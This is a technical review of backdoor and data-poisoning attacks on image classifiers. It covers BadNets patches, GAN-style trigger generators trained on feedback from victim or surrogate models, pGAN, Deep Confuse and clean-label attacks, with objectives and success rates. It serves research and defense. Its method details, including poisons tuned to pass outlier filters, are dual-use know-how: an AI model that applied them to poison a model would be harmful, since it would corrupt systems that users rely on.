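# Backdoor triggers made by generative adversarial networks, and the effect of feedback from the target model

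## Backdoors, generative networks and kinds of feedback

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, during training. The classifier labels ordinary pictures as normal, but it gives any picture containing a certain pattern, the trigger, a label the attacker chose in advance, the target label. Someone who tests the classifier only on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong.

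In 2017 researchers made their first triggers by hand. Others soon began to train a second neural network, a trigger generator, to design them. Many of these generators are trained with feedback from the classifier under attack (the target model, or victim) or from a surrogate, a classifier the attacker trains to stand in for a victim they can't access. This feedback can be the classifier's losses, gradients, internal features or outputs. The literature often calls such generators generative adversarial networks (GANs), sometimes loosely. Methods differ greatly in what the attacker must control to get the feedback.

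### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an image and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Training requires images with known labels and a loss function, which is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. If $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss on an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss:

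$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

For a deep network, training software approximates the solution in small steps. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats with the next batch of images. Backpropagation, the method for computing the gradient, works backward from the loss through the layers of the network. It can continue past the first layer to the pixels of the image and, if another network produced those pixels, into that network's weights. This lets a trigger generator learn from a classifier's loss.

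Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made their triggers without a generator. Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copy the label they wanted. They added these copies to the training set and trained a standard network on it. That corner is always dark in the original images, so the bright pixels appeared only in images with false labels.

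*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) splits the loss on such a mixture into two sums, with a tilde marking the poisoned images and their labels:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

Minimizing the first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second sum falls when the classifier assigns the attacker's label to images with the bright pixel. Ordinary training lowers both at once, so the trainer's own procedure installs the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their trained networks appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

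Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. With a single pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. The attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. In some runs, however, they had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which limits how far the results apply to an attacker who only supplies data.

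The next experiments used US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. A backdoored network also classified a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

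The fixed patch is still the standard example of a backdoor trigger, but it is dated. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that many classical defenses, which clean the training data or reconstruct the trigger from the model, work against a reusable patch but struggle when the trigger changes with each image. A generator appeals to attackers largely because it can produce a different trigger for each image.

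An adversarial example resembles a backdoor attack, but it is an input altered slightly so that an ordinary, unpoisoned model misclassifies it. The attacker does not interfere with training and instead searches for a weakness the model already has, either by using its gradients or by sending it many queries. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is introduced by the attacker. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Generated triggers make the two attacks harder to separate. A generator that learns from the loss of a clean classifier is solving the adversarial-example problem, and its output may fool unpoisoned models. A careful study therefore also reports a clean-model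 control, which measures how often the same trigger succeeds on an unpoisoned model.

The other related attack is poisoning meant to ruin the model's overall accuracy. For instance, an attacker can flip many training labels so that the model becomes unreliable on everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, because accuracy drops. A backdoor attack must instead leave accuracy on ordinary images unchanged, or the user will reject the model.

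### Labels, poison rates and success rates

The BadNets attack is a dirty-label attack because it puts the target label on images from other classes. Anyone who looks at a 3 labelled as a 7 can see the mistake. A clean-label attack alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is harder to detect by inspection but usually takes more poisoned images, because the network can learn the label from the picture itself and ignore the trigger.

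The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, which authors compute over either the whole training set or the target class. If a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes and the attacker alters 500 images of the target class, the poison rate is 1% of the whole set or 10% of the class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives the two ratios separate symbols. Clean-label attacks alter only images in the target class, so they look much more modest when the rate is computed over the whole set.

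Two test figures describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model labels correctly. It is most informative when compared with the clean accuracy of a model trained without a backdoor. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model gives the target label. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 1,000 of them belong to the target class. The tester excludes those 1,000, because the target label is already correct for them, and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model gives 8,550 of these the target label, the ASR is 8,550 / 9,000, or 95%.

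*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves the target class out when measuring attack success, but the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues averages over the whole test distribution. The choice hardly matters for a strong attack. If the 1,000 target-class images all keep their label, including them raises a 95% success rate to 95.5%. The choice matters a lot for a weak attack. On a classifier that makes no mistakes, a trigger with no effect scores 0% if the target class is left out and 10% if it is included.

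*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a third convention. It counts only images that the backdoored model labelled correctly before the trigger was added, which excludes errors unrelated to the backdoor. An early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), also measured the success rate with a wrong key, meaning a trigger other than the planted one. This check deserves wider use. The rate should ideally be 0%, since a high value would mean that the model responds to strange patterns in general, not just the attacker's.

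### GANs, and generators without a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data and not from $G$. Both work on one quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

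$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator $D$ learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator $G$ learns to produce images that $D$ classifies as real. Training alternates between one or more gradient steps for $D$ and one for $G$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, at which $G$ reproduces the data distribution exactly and $D$ outputs one half for every image. They recommended that in practice $G$ maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of using the second term, because early in training $D$ rejects the poor generated images so confidently that this term gives $G$ almost no gradient. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe two further failures. Learning stalls if one network gets far ahead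 of the other, and even a balanced pair can end in mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing a few high-scoring images that lack the variety of the data.

The first term of the formula does not contain $G$. The generator therefore never learns from a real image directly, and whatever it picks up about real images reaches it through the discriminator's gradient. In that sense a GAN already trains a generator on feedback from a classifier, one with the two classes "real" and "fake". A trigger generator is what results from putting the victim, or a surrogate, in the discriminator's place and the target label $t$ in the place of "real". In a common version the generator $g_\xi$, with weights $\xi$, draws a faint pattern for each image $x$, and the attacker looks for

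$$\min_\xi \sum_x L\big(f_\theta(x + g_\xi(x)), \, t\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|g_\xi(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the pattern faint. Nothing in this objective compares real images with fake ones.

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) say that GANs inspired their Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), but they train its generator with the target model instead of a discriminator. The generator and the target model cooperate to lower the same loss on triggered images, whereas a GAN's two networks push one quantity in opposite directions. In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) call their trigger generator a GAN, although it is an autoencoder or a U-Net (networks that map one image to another) and its stated objective has no discriminator.

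Conversely, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues that used a genuine GAN but no signal from any classifier. The attack trained the GAN on the training images and used it to blend pictures of different classes. The term "GAN-based" therefore doesn't show whether a method has a discriminator or whether it uses feedback from the target model.

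Other papers use similar terms but plant backdoors inside generative models. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) backdoored GANs by hiding the trigger in the noise input. When the last number of the noise vector is −100, the generator draws from a second distribution chosen by the attacker, and on other noise it behaves normally. They trained it with two discriminators, one for each distribution. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) added a small network that perturbs the inputs of an image-generating GAN, then passed the GAN's output to a diffusion model, another kind of image generator. They measured success with their own proxy. Both attacks aim to change the generated image, whereas attacks on classifiers aim to cause a wrong label, so their scores are not comparable with an ASR.

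### Where the feedback comes from

Attacks on classifiers fall into five groups according to which model supplies the feedback. In every group, the attacker must also be able to add the trigger to inputs once the victim model is in use.

| Source of feedback | State of that model while the trigger takes shape | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| None | No classifier takes part | Part of the victim's training data, with its labels in a dirty-label attack |
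| Frozen surrogate | Already trained, weights fixed | The same, plus a stand-in classifier for a similar task |
| Retrained surrogate | Learning the poisoned data in a rehearsal | The same, plus data and computing power to train the stand-in on the poison |
| Shared model in federated learning | The real model, changing from round to round | One or more participants: their data, local training and updates |
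| The victim, under joint training | The real model, learning alongside the generator | The victim's whole training run |

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box do not correspond exactly to this table, because they often describe what an attacker knows rather than what the attacker controls. A participant in federated learning, for example, sees every weight of the shared model but controls only a small part of its training.

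Without feedback, the attacker chooses a trigger, or a rule for sampling one, and relies on the victim's training to teach the model the trigger. The BadNets patch is one example. Another is the Random Backdoor of Salem and colleagues, which fills a small patch with random values and places it at random in one of several permitted locations. No classifier influences these triggers, so they are the natural baseline for testing whether feedback helps.

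A frozen surrogate lets the attacker search for a pattern that already pushes images toward the target class. Li and colleagues describe an early search of this kind, by Liao and colleagues, which went through a dataset image by image to build one small perturbation that moved all of them toward the target class's decision boundary. The attacker then added the perturbation to training images and retrained the model. In that attack the frozen model was also the later victim, but a true surrogate is a separate network, so the pattern has to transfer. NIST cites work that attributes transfer to two main factors, the target model's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. A frozen model has also never been trained on the trigger together with the target label. Its gradient therefore reflects how the pattern affects a clean model, and gives little information about how readily a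 network in training would learn to associate the pattern with that label.

Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data is meant to close that second gap. The attacker simulates the victim's training and adjusts the generator while the surrogate learns the backdoor. Doing this exactly would take a full training run for every change to the generator, so practical methods update the two networks in turns. Salem and colleagues tried something close to this when they relaxed their assumptions. They trained a generator together with their own classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, then used the finished generator only to make poisoned data for a separate MNIST classifier. In this setting, the attacker still only supplies training data to the victim. The accuracy of the simulation depends on how well the attacker guesses the victim's architecture, data and training recipe.

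In federated learning, many clients train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server merges their updates into the next version. A malicious client receives the shared model like any other client, so it can compute gradients on the target model itself. Qiao and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the malicious devices, their data and their local training, but doesn't know the server's merging rule. Each time the server selects a malicious client, the client first freezes the model and trains the generator to alter images faintly so that the model gives them the target label. It then freezes the generator, trains the model on clean and triggered images, and sends the update to the server. The next time the client is selected, it continues training the same generator against the new shared model. Qiao and colleagues report an attack success rate above 98%. They also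 tried alternating updates to the generator and the model, but found that training was unstable and the backdoor was weaker.

That instability may be particular to their setting. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024), which deals with classifiers of graphs instead of images, does alternate between training the local model and training the trigger generator. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), the attacker waits until the shared model has nearly converged, then optimises a trigger for each class directly, using a gradient method common in work on adversarial examples, and merges the triggers from all compromised clients. In all of these attacks, honest clients also keep sending updates, so the attacker influences the shared model but does not fully control it.

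Joint training removes that limit because the model that supplies the gradients is the one that will be used, so the triggers don't have to transfer to another model. In BaN, Salem and colleagues compute the victim model's loss on clean images and its loss on images with freshly generated triggers. They update the victim with the sum of the two losses and the generator with the triggered loss alone, so each adapts to the other. This requires the attacker to control the entire training run. Gu and colleagues had described two cases in which an attacker might have this control. A user either sends data and a network design to an outside trainer or downloads a pre-trained model, and checks only the accuracy on held-out images. But an attacker with that control can already get almost every MNIST digit misread by adding one bright pixel. When a hand-made patch comes so close to 100%, feedback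 can barely raise the ASR, so it has to offer some other benefit, such as triggers that people do not notice or that defenses fail to reconstruct.

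## The classifier as a player in the generator's training, 2017–2019

Between 2017 and 2019, three research teams each trained a network to make poisoned images, using a classifier's loss as part of the training signal. These were the first poison generators to learn from a classifier, and their attacks used no backdoor trigger. All three teams wanted the victim model to do badly on ordinary images, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Like every later trigger generator, theirs faced the difficulty that the attacker chooses the data, but the effect appears only after someone has trained a model on it.

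### The two-level problem

Let $T$ be the clean training set, $P$ the poisoned images the attacker adds, and $V$ a set of clean images that the attacker keeps back to measure the damage. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{P} \sum_{(x,y) \in V} L(f_{\theta^*}(x), y) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in T \cup P} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training. The left-hand part is the attacker's search, which requires training a new model for each candidate $P$. Problems with this nested form are called bilevel.

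Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, set out why the problem is so expensive. To improve a poisoned image $p$ in small steps, the attacker needs to know how the loss on $V$ changes with the pixels of $p$. But $p$ is not in $V$. Its pixels affect that loss only by changing the weights at which training ends, so the gradient has to run through the training. If training reaches an exact optimum, the gradient is

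$$\frac{d L_V}{d p} = -\,(\nabla_p \nabla_\theta L_T)\,(\nabla_\theta^2 L_T)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_V$$

where $L_V$ is the loss on $V$ and $L_T$ the loss on the poisoned training set. The last factor is how the damage depends on the weights, which backpropagation gives cheaply. The first is how the pixels of $p$ change the training gradient. The middle factor, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, converts that change into a shift of the final weights. For a model with $n$ weights the matrix has $n^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $n^3$. One convolutional network in their experiments had more than 450,000 weights, so its matrix would have over 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they still assume that training has reached its optimum precisely, which is rarely true of deep networks.

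Muñoz-González and colleagues instead stopped the victim's training after a fixed number of steps and backpropagated through those steps, recomputing the earlier weights to save memory. Against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the attack almost doubled the error with less than 6% poison. Against the convolutional network, 10 poisoned images in a training set of about 1,000 raised the error only slightly. The method also scales badly. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) ran it on the full MNIST set with 3% poison. The poison for a small convolutional network took 2,153 hours to make and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

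The problem is easier to follow if the victim takes a single training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned image, which has the label $y_p$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(p), y_p), \qquad \frac{d L_V(\theta')}{d p} = -\eta \, \big(\nabla_p \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(p), y_p)\big) \, \nabla_\theta L_V(\theta')$$

The inverse matrix no longer appears, but a second derivative remains because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. The three attacks differ mainly in how they handle the second derivative.

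### Yang and colleagues: a reward instead of a second derivative

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, wrote out this one-step gradient and judged the second derivative too difficult to calculate from a formula. Their baseline, the direct method, estimated the gradient one pixel at a time. It changed a pixel of the poisoned image slightly, updated the victim on the result, and measured how much the loss on a group of normal images had changed. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so each small improvement to an image took hundreds or thousands of trials.

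Their faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, as the generator. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a training image, give it a wrong label (a 5 labelled as 6, for instance), and pass it through an autoencoder trained beforehand to reproduce images.
2. Update the victim on the resulting image.
3. Run a group of normal images through the updated victim. Record their total loss, and the gradient of that loss with respect to their own pixels.
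4. Subtract the previous round's loss from the new one. The difference acts as a reward that weights the gradient, so a round that did less damage than the one before counts against the generator.
5. Update the autoencoder with the weighted gradient, generate the next version of the poisoned image, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

Yang and colleagues call the victim model the discriminator, by analogy with a GAN, although it classifies digits or objects and doesn't judge whether images are real. Before the attack, its accuracy was 96.8% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image and the victim's lowest accuracy, for the largest and smallest groups of normal images.

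| Dataset and group size | Time, generator | Time, direct method | Accuracy, generator | Accuracy, direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 3.9 s | 346 s | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 10 | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 14.4 s | 3,448 s | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 12.6 s | 260 s | 23.4% | 20.8% |

The headline speed-up of 239 times comes from CIFAR-10 with the large group. On MNIST with the small group, the generator saved almost no time over the direct method and did less damage. The generator's speed advantage grows as each trial takes longer, because the direct method repeats the trial for every pixel while the generator needs only one update of the victim per round.

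It is less clear what the generator learns from the victim. Step 3 differentiates the loss with respect to the normal images, which gives the direction in which to change a normal image so that the updated victim misclassifies it. This is how one makes an adversarial example. The attacker instead needs to know how to change the poisoned image so that a victim trained on it misclassifies unaltered normal images. Yang and colleagues write that their method calculates the second derivative implicitly, but no step of the algorithm differentiates through the victim's update. Only the reward, a single number per round, reflects how the poison affected the training. The gradient may still help, for example if features that make a normal 5 look like a 6 also make a confusing training image. Yang and colleagues did not run the generator with the reward alone, so their results can't separate the effects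 of the two signals.

The low accuracies are also weak evidence about ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' equations, the victim takes its step on the poisoned image alone, with no clean images in the batch to offset it. In one MNIST test, a wrongly labelled starting image had already cut accuracy to about 70% before any optimisation. Networks trained to convergence on mostly clean data lose much less accuracy. When Lu and colleagues poisoned MNIST at a rate of 3% with plain label flips, a three-layer network lost 0.05 percentage points. Yang and colleagues expected regular retraining of larger networks to weaken their attack.

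Their poison was also easy to spot. On MNIST, the victim model's loss was higher on every mislabelled image they tested than on any normal image, and they proposed a detector based on that gap.

### pGAN: hiding and harming at once

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, objected that Yang's method gives the attacker no control over how detectable the poison is. Their attack, pGAN, brings back a real discriminator and keeps the classifier as a third player. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into images that carry a label the attacker has picked. The discriminator $D$ compares them with real images of that class. The classifier $C$, either a copy of the victim or a surrogate, trains on a mixture of real images from all classes and generated ones. In the formula for the game, $\mathbb{V}$ is the usual GAN objective for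 $G$ and $D$, applied to images of that class, and $\mathbb{W}$ is the classifier's training loss with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{W} = -\big(\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z[L_C(G(z))] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_x[L_C(x)]\big)$$

$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C} \; \alpha \mathbb{V} + (1 - \alpha) \mathbb{W}$$

$\lambda$ is the share of generated images in the classifier's training mixture. The discriminator raises $\mathbb{V}$, and the classifier raises $\mathbb{W}$ by fitting its data. The generator is trained to lower both, which pushes it toward images that pass as genuine members of their class but are hard for the classifier to fit. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two goals. At $\alpha = 1$ the classifier's term drops out and pGAN is an ordinary GAN for one class, while at $\alpha = 0$ the generator is trained only against the classifier, without regard to detection. In the MNIST experiments,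 each round had four steps for the discriminator, four for the classifier and one for the generator.

pGAN leaves the second derivative out. The generator's gradient shows how to raise the current classifier's loss on the generated images themselves, whereas the attacker wants a high loss on clean images after training. The two can come apart, because a classifier may fail to fit some odd images and still label everything else correctly. Except where the attacker alters the whole training set, Lu and colleagues make the same objection to attacks that try to raise the very loss that the victim lowers. When they rewrote their own attack in that form, it did no damage to neural networks, and one network's accuracy even rose by 0.42 points.

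pGAN did better than that, and the discriminator is a plausible reason. If the images must resemble real 5s, those that a classifier finds hardest lie near the border with another digit, where they can move the decision boundary. A toy experiment with two overlapping clouds of points fits this reading. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the poison drifted into the overlap. At $\alpha = 0$ it settled far from both clouds, where it did serious damage to an unfiltered logistic regression but would have been easy to remove as outliers.

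The main experiment used two MNIST digits, 3 and 5, with the poison labelled as 5. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the defender's outlier detectors on 500 trusted images per class, used them to filter the poisoned data, and trained a new classifier on what was left. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the test error rose from 2.5% to over 12% when poison made up 40% of the training set. The generated images replaced real 5s, so four out of five images labelled 5 were then fake. For every $\alpha$ from 0.1 upward, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the generated images than of the genuine ones. The attack had less effect on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

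The experiment also gives some evidence that feedback helps. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the weight of the classifier's loss, and the damage shrank as $\alpha$ went from 0.1 to 0.9. A comparison with an attack that used no generator also suggests this. The team relabelled the real 3s closest to the average 5, so that the false labels would be hard to detect, and this did less damage than pGAN under the same filter. They expected unrestricted label flipping to beat pGAN if the defender used no filter. So the classifier's signal was useful for finding harmful images that a filter would accept, but perhaps not when there was no filter.

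In the ten-class test, the attacker wanted 3s misread as 5s. The team trained pGAN with a surrogate classifier trained only on those two digits, then poisoned the 10,000-image training set of a classifier for all ten digits. Poisoning 4% of the set, or 400 images, raised the share of 3s read as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. For comparison, a typical sample of 10,000 MNIST digits contains only about 900 fives.

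Two further tests show where the attack weakens. The first varied the $\lambda$ used to train pGAN and kept the injected poison at 20%. Generators trained with a small $\lambda$ did little harm. The paper explains that $\lambda$ multiplies the classifier's part of the generator's objective, so when $\lambda$ is small, the discriminator's gradient dominates and the generator learns mostly to avoid detection. (The printed training algorithm omits $\lambda$ from the generator's step, so the explanation fits the formula better than the procedure.) The paper recommends training with a large $\lambda$ even if the attacker will inject only a few images. The second test increased the victim's training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images with the poison rate fixed at 20%, and the gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed steadily.

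### Deep Confuse: holding the generator still

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, changed the assumptions. Their attack, Deep Confuse, alters every training image, but only by faint noise, and leaves all the labels correct. This suits an owner who has to release a dataset and does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. The generator $g_\xi$ maps each image to a noise pattern in which no pixel value exceeds a bound $\epsilon$, and the attacker looks for

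$$\max_\xi \sum_{(x,y)} L(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x), y) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\xi) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L(f_\theta(x + g_\xi(x)), y)$$

Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged when training alternated as in a GAN, with one step for the classifier on noisy images and one for the generator. This is probably because the classifier's weights at any moment result from training on many earlier versions of the noise, so the generator is updated against a classifier that training on its current noise would not produce. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and a common remedy there is to freeze a copy of one network so that the other has a fixed target for a while.

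Deep Confuse separates the two updates in the same spirit. Each trial starts with a new classifier with random weights. The attacker freezes the generator, trains the classifier on the noisy images, and records its weights $\theta_i$ and the images used at every step. Then the attacker replays the recording. At each step the procedure makes a pseudo-update, a training step that it calculates only to see where it would lead, and adjusts the generator to raise the loss on the clean image after that step:

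$$\theta' = \theta_i - \eta \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_i}(x + g_\xi(x)), y), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta_g \nabla_\xi L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)$$

The last loss contains the clean image $x$ with no noise added, so $\xi$ can affect it only through $\theta'$. Its gradient with respect to $\xi$ must therefore be computed through the training step, and it includes the second derivative that Yang and colleagues had avoided. The gradient still accounts for only one training step, since it treats $\theta_i$ as constant even though earlier noise helped to produce $\theta_i$.

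Storing a full recording takes a lot of memory, so a second version of the algorithm keeps two copies of the generator instead. One copy stays fixed and supplies the noise for the classifier's training, while the other learns from the pseudo-updates. At the end of each trial, the learned weights replace the fixed ones. Feng and colleagues ran 500 trials, each with a newly trained classifier.

Training on the altered images reduced classifiers' test accuracy from 99.32% to 0.25% on MNIST, from 77.28% to 28.77% on CIFAR-10, and from 88.5% to 54.2% on a two-class subset of ImageNet, where random guessing would score 50%. The MNIST noise was large, with a bound of 0.3, and accuracy dropped suddenly once the bound passed 0.15. The noise also worked against models that had not been used to train it, including larger convolutional networks and a random forest, which has no gradients.

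The MNIST classifier's accuracy of 0.25% is far below the 10% that guessing would give, so it had learned something definite and wrong. To find out what, Feng and colleagues showed the classifiers the noise alone. The classifiers recovered the correct class from the noise of unseen test images 95% of the time on MNIST, 93% on ImageNet and 73% on CIFAR-10. The generator had in effect encoded the label in the noise, and the classifiers had learned to rely on that instead of the picture. In a variant for chosen errors, the attacker lowers the loss for a false label instead of raising it for the true one. When each digit was assigned to the next one up, the classifier put 79.7% of clean test digits in the assigned class.

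### Whether the feedback was needed

Later tests suggest that Deep Confuse's goal can be reached without tracking the victim classifier as it trains. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) computed its perturbations from a classifier that was already trained and frozen. It reports that on CIFAR-10 a standard network, ResNet-18, reached 6.25% accuracy after training on these perturbations, against 31.10% for Deep Confuse. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) used synthetic noise that a linear classifier can sort by class. This noise did as much damage as the advanced attacks, some of which need hours or days on a graphics processor. An attacker who only wants to encode labels in noise therefore needs no guidance from a classifier. Accordingly, ShortcutGen, a generator from 2022, used an untrained classifier.

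These low-compute methods depend on altering the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues tested one such attack on CIFAR-10, adding noise that makes the training images easier to fit. ResNet-18 reached 94.95% accuracy without an attack, 19.93% when every image was altered, and 86.85% when 20% of the images were left clean.

The victim's response to training does matter when the attacker can only add a few images. Lu and colleagues also used an autoencoder as their generator, but approximated the full gradient through training, including the inverse matrix. On a three-layer MNIST network with 3% poison, their attack lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points if the classifier did not retrain between the generator's updates, 1.01 points if it took one step, and 1.50 if it took twenty. pGAN lowered the same network's accuracy by 1.09 points. On a convolutional network, the full gradient lowered accuracy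 by 1.11 points and pGAN by 0.74. The feedback clearly helped, but the attack did very little damage and needed a lot of computation. Making the poison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and the poison lowered the network's accuracy by 5.5 points.

Work on the two-level problem has continued. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) trains a poison generator on a small part of the data and applies it to the rest, though its algorithm converges poorly against victims that defend themselves by training on strongly perturbed images. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026), the best defence tested restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to only 54.78%, so the threat to whole datasets remains. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups Yang's method, Deep Confuse and pGAN as generative attacks,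 and lists successors that use GANs to poison federated learning and a recommender system for cloud services.

### From lower accuracy to triggers

Muñoz-González and colleagues noted that backdoors remain a danger for models trained on large datasets, where pGAN does less general damage. They suggested using pGAN with a suitable surrogate for more targeted attacks, but did not try it on a backdoor. Deep Confuse was closer to a backdoor attack, although it was not designed as one. Its classifiers responded to a generated pattern, as backdoored classifiers do, but the attacker never added the pattern to an image at test time.

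Adding it changes the mathematics in the attacker's favour. For a backdoor with target label $t$, the attacker wants a low loss on $x + g_\xi(x)$ with the label $t$, and the gradient for the generator has two parts:

$$\frac{d L}{d \xi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi}\bigg|_{\theta^* \text{ fixed}} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \xi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L$$

The second part runs through the victim's training and takes as much computation as before. The first part is zero in an attack on general accuracy, because the test images are clean, but not in a backdoor attack, because the generator also alters the test image. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier gives the first part with little computation. A trigger generator can therefore ignore the second part and still get a usable signal, as BaN did in 2020.

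## GAN-made poisons with correct labels, 2018–2021

An attacker who mislabels poisoned images risks discovery if someone inspects the data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry measured this risk in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They hid 100 mislabelled images with a trigger among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and inspected the 300 training images whose labels the classifier rated least probable. More than 20 of these were poisoned, and their labels were plainly wrong. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by keeping the labels correct. Between 2018 and 2021, three teams used GANs or related generators to make such attacks work. The teams differed in how much information they used from a classifier.

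### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

The usual training loss for an image is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the image's label. If $s_y$ is the network's raw score for that label, before it turns scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1$$

A correctly labelled bird with $p_y = 0.98$ pushes the score up with a force of 0.02. A dog labelled as a bird, with $p_y = 0.01$, pushes it up with a force of 0.99, about fifty times as hard, and keeps doing so until the network learns some feature that predicts the false label. The trigger is the one feature that all the mislabelled images share. The network can classify real birds without the trigger, and only a few of them carry it, so training on them links it only weakly to the label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, a revised version of the work, Turner, Tsipras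 and Mądry (2019) give the same explanation in general terms, saying that training gives more weight to the images a model gets wrong.

Their baseline was the BadNets attack restricted to correctly labeled images, with a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They took each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as the target and poisoned between 0.4% and 100% of its 5,000 images. With 25% of the images (1,250) poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images were enough for a very effective attack.

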